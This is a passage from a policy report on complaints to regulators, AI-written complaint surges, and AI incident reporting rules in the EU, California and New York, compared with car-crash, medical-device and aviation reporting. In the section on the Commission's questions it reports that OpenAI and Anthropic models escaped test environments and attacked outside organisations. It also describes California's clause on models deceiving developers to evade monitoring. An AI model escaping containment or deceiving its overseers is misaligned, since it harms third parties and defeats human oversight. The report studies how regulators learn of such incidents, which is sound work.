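The legal dispute is about what counts as an investigation. The law requires the ICO to investigate each complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell the person the outcome. The ICO told the campaigners that its initial sorting counts as an investigation. Their lawyers, Mishcon de Reya, dispute this in *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), a letter written for Jim Killock, who runs Open Rights Group. They rely partly on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which do not bind British courts but often influence them. In one, the court held that the complaints procedure must be able to protect people's rights effectively and is not like a petition.

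In the British case *Delo*, the Court of Appeal held that the ICO must consider every complaint but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further. It can stop after saying whether a breach is likely, without deciding whether one happened. The court also accepted that the ICO could stop handling a complaint and use it to inform a wider investigation. Mishcon de Reya argue that the ICO must at least do enough work to form a view on whether a breach is likely. The ICO therefore seems entitled to read a complaint, tell the person that the organisation probably obeyed the law, and do no more. Its legal position is weaker if it records a complaint and gives no view at all.

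Winning this argument might not achieve much for a person who wants redress, because the ICO cannot award compensation. If the ICO wrote that a breach was likely, the letter could help the applicant in case A negotiate with the employer.

### Complaints written with AI

While the ICO was designing its new system, people were starting to use AI to write their complaints. In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service estimated that AI was likely to have contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. The estimate came from an early analysis of a small sample, whose size the service did not give. It covers only replies sent after an investigator had given a first view, so it does not show how many people used AI to write their original complaint. "Contributed" might mean anything from correcting the spelling to writing the whole reply.

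Some of these replies were clearer and better organised than they might have been without AI. The service thinks AI can particularly help people who struggle to express themselves in writing or who face a language barrier. Other replies were long and incoherent, or cited laws and ombudsman decisions that did not exist. Heavy use of AI also seemed to make some people less willing to compromise, so more cases went to an ombudsman for a final decision.

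The worst examples came from professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of a customer's award. Some sent about 200 pages in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports the service's warning that checking such material delays outcomes for everyone.

Other public services have had experiences similar to the ombudsman's. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other reputable sources linked AI to a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service. Ten of these concerned regulatory complaints. In most of the 84 cases, ordinary people seemed to be acting in good faith. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload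 in 2025, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants were more likely to win.

Their method favours cases where somebody has already blamed AI, and they say it cannot show how much of any increase AI caused. This limitation matters when reading *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026). Chen cites research by Schmitz and reports that complaints to the bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026 because ordinary people finally had the tools to file them.

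The bureau's own figures support the size of the rise, but over different dates. Complaints grew roughly fivefold, from about 1.3 million in 2022 to 6.6 million in 2025. The figures do not support the explanation, because complaints had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The bureau blames several things, including credit repair firms that dispute accurate information for a fee, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools. In its annual report, it accused "bad actors" of using language models and AI agents to send "duplicative and spurious" complaints, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

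Two analyses of the complaints help to separate these causes. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaint descriptions from January 2022 to August 2024 and estimated that AI had helped to write roughly 18% of the text by the end of that period. That share is large, but far too small to account for most of the growth up to then. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* found that 59.3% of the descriptions published in 2025 matched another word for word, compared with 3.2% in 2015. People can produce identical complaints with a template and no AI. A chatbot would be more likely to word each one differently, so this kind of count would miss the copying.

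The 59.3% covers only complaints with published descriptions, about 1.2 million in 2025, so it may not hold for all 6.6 million. Identical wording also does not prove that a complaint is false. Lipson advises people who do not want to use AI to start from one of Which?'s template letters, and two customers with the same genuine problem may well send the same letter.

Companies' own judgements are not a reliable guide either. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud, and a single credit agency accounted for more than 90% of these. The more likely explanation is that credit agencies apply the label differently, though this one may have attracted nearly all the fraud. Companies also have a reason to overuse the label if it lets them dismiss complaints against themselves.

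### Making complaints easier without swamping the people who read them

The case for letting people use AI to complain is strong, because many people with a genuine grievance never do. According to the National Audit Office's figures, about five million users of public services had a genuine grievance in 2014 but did not complain. If AI led one in five of them to complain, public services would receive about a million more complaints a year. Many would be justified, and staff would have to read all of them.

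The quickest way to reduce the number of complaints is to make complaining harder again, as governments did in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Fees and similar barriers work, but they are most likely to deter people who are poor or less comfortable with computers. A £20 fee would hardly deter a firm that hopes to keep 30% of a large award, but it might stop the parent in case B, whose benefit has just been cut off. The CFPB's identity checks are easier to defend, since they make mass filing harder and take most people only a minute or two, though people without a mobile phone will need another way to complain.

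Other measures would affect careless or dishonest complainants more than honest ones. The Financial Ombudsman Service could limit replies to ten pages unless someone has a good reason to write more. This would restrain the professionals who send 200 pages but would affect few customers. Complaint forms could have fields for what happened, when, how much the person lost and what they want, with a note that nobody needs to cite the law. Customers do not need to find precedents for an ombudsman who decides what is fair and reasonable, and those who know this have less reason to ask a chatbot for them.

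Duplicate complaints need more care because they may come from different people. Staff can answer a complaint once if the same person sends it 40 times. But if 40 people send identical complaints about the same lender, staff could investigate the common question once and would still have to check each person's account and reply to each of them. Software that deleted 39 of those complaints would save time but remove evidence that 40 people might have been harmed.

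## Incident reports that AI companies are required to file

People complain only when they know that something went wrong and take the trouble to write. An AI company may discover a fault in its system earlier, from its own monitoring or from its business customers. A few laws now require AI companies to report serious failures to a public body.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | In force? |
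|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | The market surveillance authority where it happened, or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | Yes |
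| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

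According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Britain therefore did not require them, although British companies may have to report the same events under other laws, such as those on data breaches or medical devices.

### What Article 73 requires

Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

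- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It has at most 15 days from when it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. If somebody has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects that its system was the cause. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

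The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could make the cause harder to establish. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. It must tell the European Commission about the incident whether or not it acts.

Article 26 separately requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately and then the authorities. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the people who were harmed. A complaint under Article 85 is a separate process from incident reporting.

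Companies have objected that the definition of a serious incident is vague (DLA Piper, 2025). The Commission tried to clarify it in draft guidance, published with a reporting form in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by August 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The Commission does not appear to have issued the final version.

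### When the duty begins

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 73, but the duty to report incidents, like the right to an explanation, depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives 2 December 2027 in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* as the starting date for incident reports on the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

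Some systems will stay exempt from the reporting duty for longer. Under the amended Article 111, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launched a CV-screening tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without having to report a serious incident. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

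### General-purpose models

Providers of the large models behind chatbots have a separate reporting duty, which the Omnibus did not delay, according to the National Law Review. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

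The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, defines "undue delay." Signatories agree to send a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. They must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed still has a legal duty to report but can dispute how quickly it must do so.

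Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, and it can fine a company just for refusing to supply information (Stan, 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A few months before the law passed, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made the general case for incident reports in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. They argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems that reports reveal. They also said lawmakers should choose thresholds to suit a policy's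 aim, and gave the number of people who use a system as one possible measure. SB 53 uses computing power, which makes sense for a law about catastrophes but has little to do with how many job applicants a tool rejects.

The law requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident", which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares with the EU's serious incidents. The first is a death or bodily injury resulting from somebody stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The second is the same harm resulting from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is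 a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

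The Office of Emergency Services must also give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's. It does not owe members of the public a decision or redress. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a much higher threshold for reportable incidents, tying them to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The amended version adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

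### How the EU divides the reports

Several EU laws already require companies to report incidents, so Article 73 of the AI Act is meant to limit duplicate reporting. If the provider of an Annex III system already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to AI in medical devices. If an AI diagnostic tool misses tumours and does so more often in women, the manufacturer would report the injuries to the medical device authority and might report the discrimination separately under the AI Act. Neither report would have to cover both the injuries and the discrimination.

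When a market surveillance authority learns of a rights-related incident, it must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Since July, those bodies have had to request a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. An equality body could use an incident report to start an inquiry before receiving any complaints.

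The AI Office, rather than a national authority, receives the reports for the systems it supervises, including many that companies build on their own models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm happened. If a chatbot company with an Irish representative sold a recruitment system that discriminated against applicants in Spain, the amended article would require the AI Office to inform the Irish market surveillance authority, but it does not mention the Spanish one.

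Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have also had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting (European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*). An attack on an AI product could require a report under this law, another under data protection law if it exposed personal data, and a third under the AI Act.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point to reduce this duplication. A company would submit a report once, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the platform would send it to each authority that needs it. The proposal covers security incidents and personal data breaches under several laws, but not serious incidents under the AI Act, so it would not help a company that has to report a biased recruitment tool. It is part of a second omnibus, on data and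 cybersecurity, which the Commission published alongside the AI omnibus, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The second omnibus does not appear to have become law yet.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The reporting duty for general-purpose models had its first serious test in summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers both incidents.

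OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU, but lawyers and compliance specialists disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The duty to report is unclear partly because the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. A breach of another company's computers also has to fit one of the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident, none of which mentions hacking. The code of practice mentions cybersecurity breaches, but it cannot extend the law.

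*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an October Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for further details on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

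A company can meet a reporting deadline and still give the authority little information. About four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still asking for basic facts, including the number of incidents and the places they affected. The Commission may have been checking answers it already had.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. In September, another spokesperson had noted that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the research exemption covers these incidents, companies will have less reason to report future ones.

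SB 53 might not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach either. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach would count only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth clause describes.

### What the triggers miss

Suppose cases A, B and C happened in an EU country in 2028, when Article 73 should fully apply to the systems listed in Annex III.

CV-screening tools are on that list. If the tool in case A marks down applicants with childcare gaps, it may breach EU equality law. The Act's wording covers breaches of rights even if they are not "serious", so the vendor should report a breach within 15 days, or within two if the tool does the same in several countries. But the deadline starts only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, and an employer may have no way of noticing it.

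Suppose 20% of applicants with a childcare gap should pass the employers' cut-offs, but the tool passes only 16%. An employer with 50 such applicants would see eight pass instead of ten, which could easily be chance. Across 200 employers with 50 each, 1,600 would pass instead of 2,000, which chance could hardly explain. Only the vendor is in a position to see all 10,000 results, and it has to look for the shortfall to find it. The Act will require the vendor to monitor its system after sale but, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, does not specify how to analyse the data.

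If the tool marked CVs down for having a two-column layout, it probably wouldn't violate anyone's rights. The vendor might therefore not have to file a report, even if it discovered that thousands of people had been denied interviews as a result.

In case B, the department would not have to file a report if its data match follows fixed rules and so is not AI. If the match is AI, the wrong record might breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and the department might then have to report itself. But if an official noticed the false match the day before the payments stopped, there would probably be no serious incident. The same match could cut off another family the following week, when a different official is on duty. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU definition leaves out near misses like this one, and that no near-miss reporting system for AI is widely used. In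 other industries, confidential schemes collect near-miss reports from staff.

The chatbot in case C is not a high-risk system when it gives investment tips, so Article 73 would not apply. If the model is powerful enough, its provider would have to report serious harm to property under Article 55, but losing most of £10,000 may not count as serious. If the chatbot gave the same bad advice to 10,000 people and each lost £500, they would lose £5 million in total. Neither the Act nor the code specifies whether that is one serious incident or 10,000 minor ones. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

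None of the three cases would come close to a critical safety incident in California or New York.

A provider may also miss harms that its users can see. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were mostly technical failures, which software should be relatively good at detecting. A provider's software is less likely to detect that a user lost money months after a conversation.

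A reasonable argument for keeping the triggers narrow is that if companies had to report every wrong answer from a chatbot, they would file millions of reports and the AI Office would read almost none of them. Lower thresholds would work better for some harms if companies could report those harms in bulk, for example as a monthly count of known discrimination complaints about a recruitment tool.

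### What US crash reports achieved

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving vehicles and vehicles with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash, whereas under Article 73 a provider must first find at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm.

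Required incident reports let the regulator find patterns that a company might have dismissed by explaining each crash separately. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after it identified four reports of crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog, with the company's "Full Self-Driving" system engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports are far too few to estimate a crash rate, but they were enough to justify asking whether the system could detect and respond to poor visibility.

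The totals are much harder to interpret. The first data release covered about ten months to May 2022 and contained 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving self-driving vehicles. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, or 70%. But many Teslas had the technology, and they send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare companies. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that a rising count of AI incidents can mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that more people report incidents.

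Compulsory reports can also be late or misleading. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to the regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA began looking into why Tesla had submitted many of its reports months after the crashes.

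The order also does not require companies to report dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's self-driving taxis after a media report that one had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Nobody was hurt and the taxi did not crash, so Waymo did not have to report the incident under the order.

NHTSA has since reduced the burden on companies. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. This trade-off is probably sensible if companies use the extra days to establish the facts, but minor crashes can be the first sign of a fault that later kills somebody.

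### What US medical device reports left out

US rules for medical devices cover some near misses. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. As written, this reporting requirement is better for AI than the EU's.

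Reports about AI medical devices have been disappointingly few. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices that use AI or machine learning to 943 reports between 2010 and 2023, little more than one per device, and a handful of devices accounted for most of them. The others may have worked well, and many were recent, with little time to go wrong. But an AI system can also fail without anyone recognising a malfunction. A radiologist who overrules a program's reading of a scan may see no reason to report it, and one who wrongly accepts the reading may record the missed tumour as a human error.

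Babic and colleagues also found that the reports were a poor basis for judging safety. Fields that should have described the event and the person reporting it were often blank. The FDA's categories suit failures such as a stopped pump or a broken wire, but none clearly covers a program that becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. An investigator looking for that fault would have to read the free-text descriptions, and would find only the cases that somebody had noticed.

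A reporting trigger like the one for car crashes might help. Hospitals could report every serious missed diagnosis in which an AI program had read the scan, without first deciding whether the program or the doctor was at fault. Many of the reports would concern human mistakes. Hospitals would also need to record which program and version read each scan.

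## Voluntary, confidential and public incident reporting

The EU AI Act does not require a report of a near miss, such as the false match in case B that an official notices just in time, even though that official may be the only person who knows about it. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), US companies also have no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California's clause on deceptive models is a narrow exception. Most near misses therefore come to light only if somebody chooses to report them.

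Near misses are worth collecting because they seem to be far more common than harmful events. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

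### Why people keep quiet

Wei and Heim found that fear is one of the main reasons people in other industries don't report incidents. They worry that someone will identify them and punish them or damage their reputation, and some remain afraid even when the scheme is anonymous. In one survey of healthcare staff, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court. Reporting schemes can address this fear by hiding names, limiting penalties and sending reports to a body that has no power to punish.

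*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) explains that financial firms report AI trading failures to regulators in confidence, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid unsettling markets. The paper proposes a shared database that only regulators would fill in. Its records would give percentages instead of sums of money and omit dates. A trial on 2,999 synthetic incidents showed that analysts could find patterns in such records, but it did not show whether regulators would supply them.

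Some people do not report incidents because it takes too much effort. American companies face at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, and some of these requirements duplicate each other. A short first report, with questions later if necessary, takes less effort.

Others expect nothing to happen if they report, as did many of the public service users who never complained. A scheme can tell people what it did with their reports, or publish what it learned from them.

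### How American pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

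The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by setting up a reporting programme and asking NASA to run it, because NASA does not police airlines or investigate their accidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

Suppose that a pilot today misreads a clearance, descends too early and recovers before anything happens. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what follows:

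1. The pilot sends NASA a form, online or by post. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and address.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. If they see a hazard, they can send a warning, without identifying details, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the pilot to clarify a point.
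4. NASA removes everything that could identify the pilot, returns the strip as proof of filing and destroys the original report.
5. The anonymised account goes into a public database, and an extract may appear in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA may not ask NASA who was involved, and NASA may not disclose it to the FAA. A federal rule, quoted in NASA (2016), also bars the FAA from using the reports to take action against anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

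The FAA might still learn of the early descent from another source, such as radar. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must have reported to NASA within 10 days, which the pilot proves with the returned strip.

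NASA cannot correct a hazard itself. After it passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, for instance, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

These totals do not show how many accidents the system has prevented, which NASA accepts is unknowable, or how often a mistake happens. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an aviation safety encyclopedia, advises caution with statistics that rest only on the number of reports. Twice as many reports of early descents might mean twice as many early descents, or only that more pilots want protection from a penalty.

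### What aviation has that AI lacks

The FAA can offer not to punish pilots who report incidents because pilots need a licence, which it can suspend. AI engineers don't need a licence. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit from their employer, and a regulator's promise not to punish them would prevent neither.

Aviation staff also share training and an interest in safety. A pilot who reports a confusing taxiway may have to use it again next week, whereas an engineer who reports a biased CV-screening tool will probably never apply for a job through it. Wei and Heim point out that labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and that the AI industry has almost no unions. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. AI harms occur in many industries, so no single profession sees them all.

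Licences and unions may not be enough, however. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, where drivers need certification and many workers belong to unions, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective. One likely reason for the difference is that railway workers can use the scheme only if their company has joined, while pilots can report to NASA without asking their airline. A scheme for AI would probably do better if engineers and officials could report without their employer's agreement.

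### Seven choices in designing a scheme

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting scheme into seven choices. They derived these from the literature and used them to compare schemes in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. On these choices, ASRS and Article 73 of the EU AI Act are nearly opposite.

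| Choice | Options | ASRS | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, governments and others | Aviation staff, to NASA | Providers, to the market surveillance authority |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | From a hazard to a near miss to actual harm | Hazards and near misses | Actual harm |
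| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone, only the recipient, or nobody | Only NASA, and only for a time | The authority |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Warnings and a public database | Investigation and possibly a recall |

The case studies most clearly support keeping a body that learns from incidents separate from one that enforces rules. Few schemes do both, because a voluntary scheme will not attract many reports if reporting leads to fines, and a regulator cannot hold a company to account if it has promised not to act on what it learns. In the nine industries, regulators generally run the compulsory schemes, and bodies that cannot punish generally run the schemes for learning. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to look for incidents that would reflect badly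 on its own work.

This evidence comes from comparing cases, not from experiments. The railway scheme struggled even though NASA runs it, so separation does not guarantee candid reports, though it may be necessary for them. Wei and Heim also did not weigh the costs of reporting schemes against the benefits, and their cases are all American.

Their cases also suggest that a scheme should collect reports from several groups of people. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

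People tend to report problems with consumer products to the company they bought from. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. By that pattern, the saver in case C would tell the chatbot company first, and the usefulness of the report would depend heavily on whether the company's form has space for what went wrong and what harm it did.

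### Whether confidentiality protects the wrong people

A confidential scheme can help a company hide its mistakes. If the vendor in case A reported in confidence that its tool marked applicants down for childcare gaps, the people the tool had already rejected would not find out. If the scheme also protected the vendor from penalties, the vendor might face no consequences even if it had ignored the fault for years.

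The usual reply is that a confidential scheme can run alongside others that hold companies to account. ASRS does not replace accident investigations, and its protection does not cover deliberate violations. Airlines still have to report certain accidents to the FAA. Wei and Heim similarly suggest two schemes for AI, a voluntary one for learning and a separate one through which the public could prompt regulators to audit a company.

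Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in US states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

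Separate channels do not fully answer the objection, because rejected applicants can use a complaints channel only if they know they have something to complain about. A scheme for AI could keep the reporter's name secret but publish the name and version of the faulty tool. ASRS also removes companies' names, which works in aviation because a warning about a confusing taxiway is useful whoever reported it. A warning that "a CV-screening tool" marks down childcare gaps would be of little use to an employer deciding whether to switch off its own tool. Naming the tool would make the vendor less willing to report the fault, so the scheme would have to rely more on the vendor's staff and customers.

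### What people notice before software does

Reports from people would matter less if AI companies' own software caught most faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of Microsoft incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with only 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

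In the generative AI services, the monitors' reports were also more likely to be false alarms than people's reports (11.0% compared with 6.6%). In the other services, the monitors' reports were slightly less likely to be false alarms.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. A monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but it is less likely to detect a bad answer from a model that is running normally. Such failures made up 14.5% of the serious incidents the researchers studied in detail, and users often reported them.

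"People" in this study includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so the 38.3% does not measure how much the company learned from the public. The records come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitors may have improved since. The study also covers only detected incidents. If a tool gave thousands of applicants unfair scores and neither the monitors nor the employers detected the problem, the incident would not appear in the records.

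Reports from monitors usually went to the right team the first time, and engineers resolved those incidents faster, partly because the alerts included diagnostic details. A person who writes "the answers have got worse" gives an engineer much less information.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Anyone can look up AI incidents in several public databases. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions these databases use.

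| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do entries come from? | Submissions from the public, which the database screens | News stories that software finds and classifies | Submissions from the public, which the database screens |
| What counts as an incident? | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | An event in which AI leads to harm, directly or indirectly | A sudden event that becomes public and causes harm or could do so |
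| What is it likely to miss? | Events that its contributors do not hear about | Events that the news media do not cover | Gradual harms, and any that stay private |

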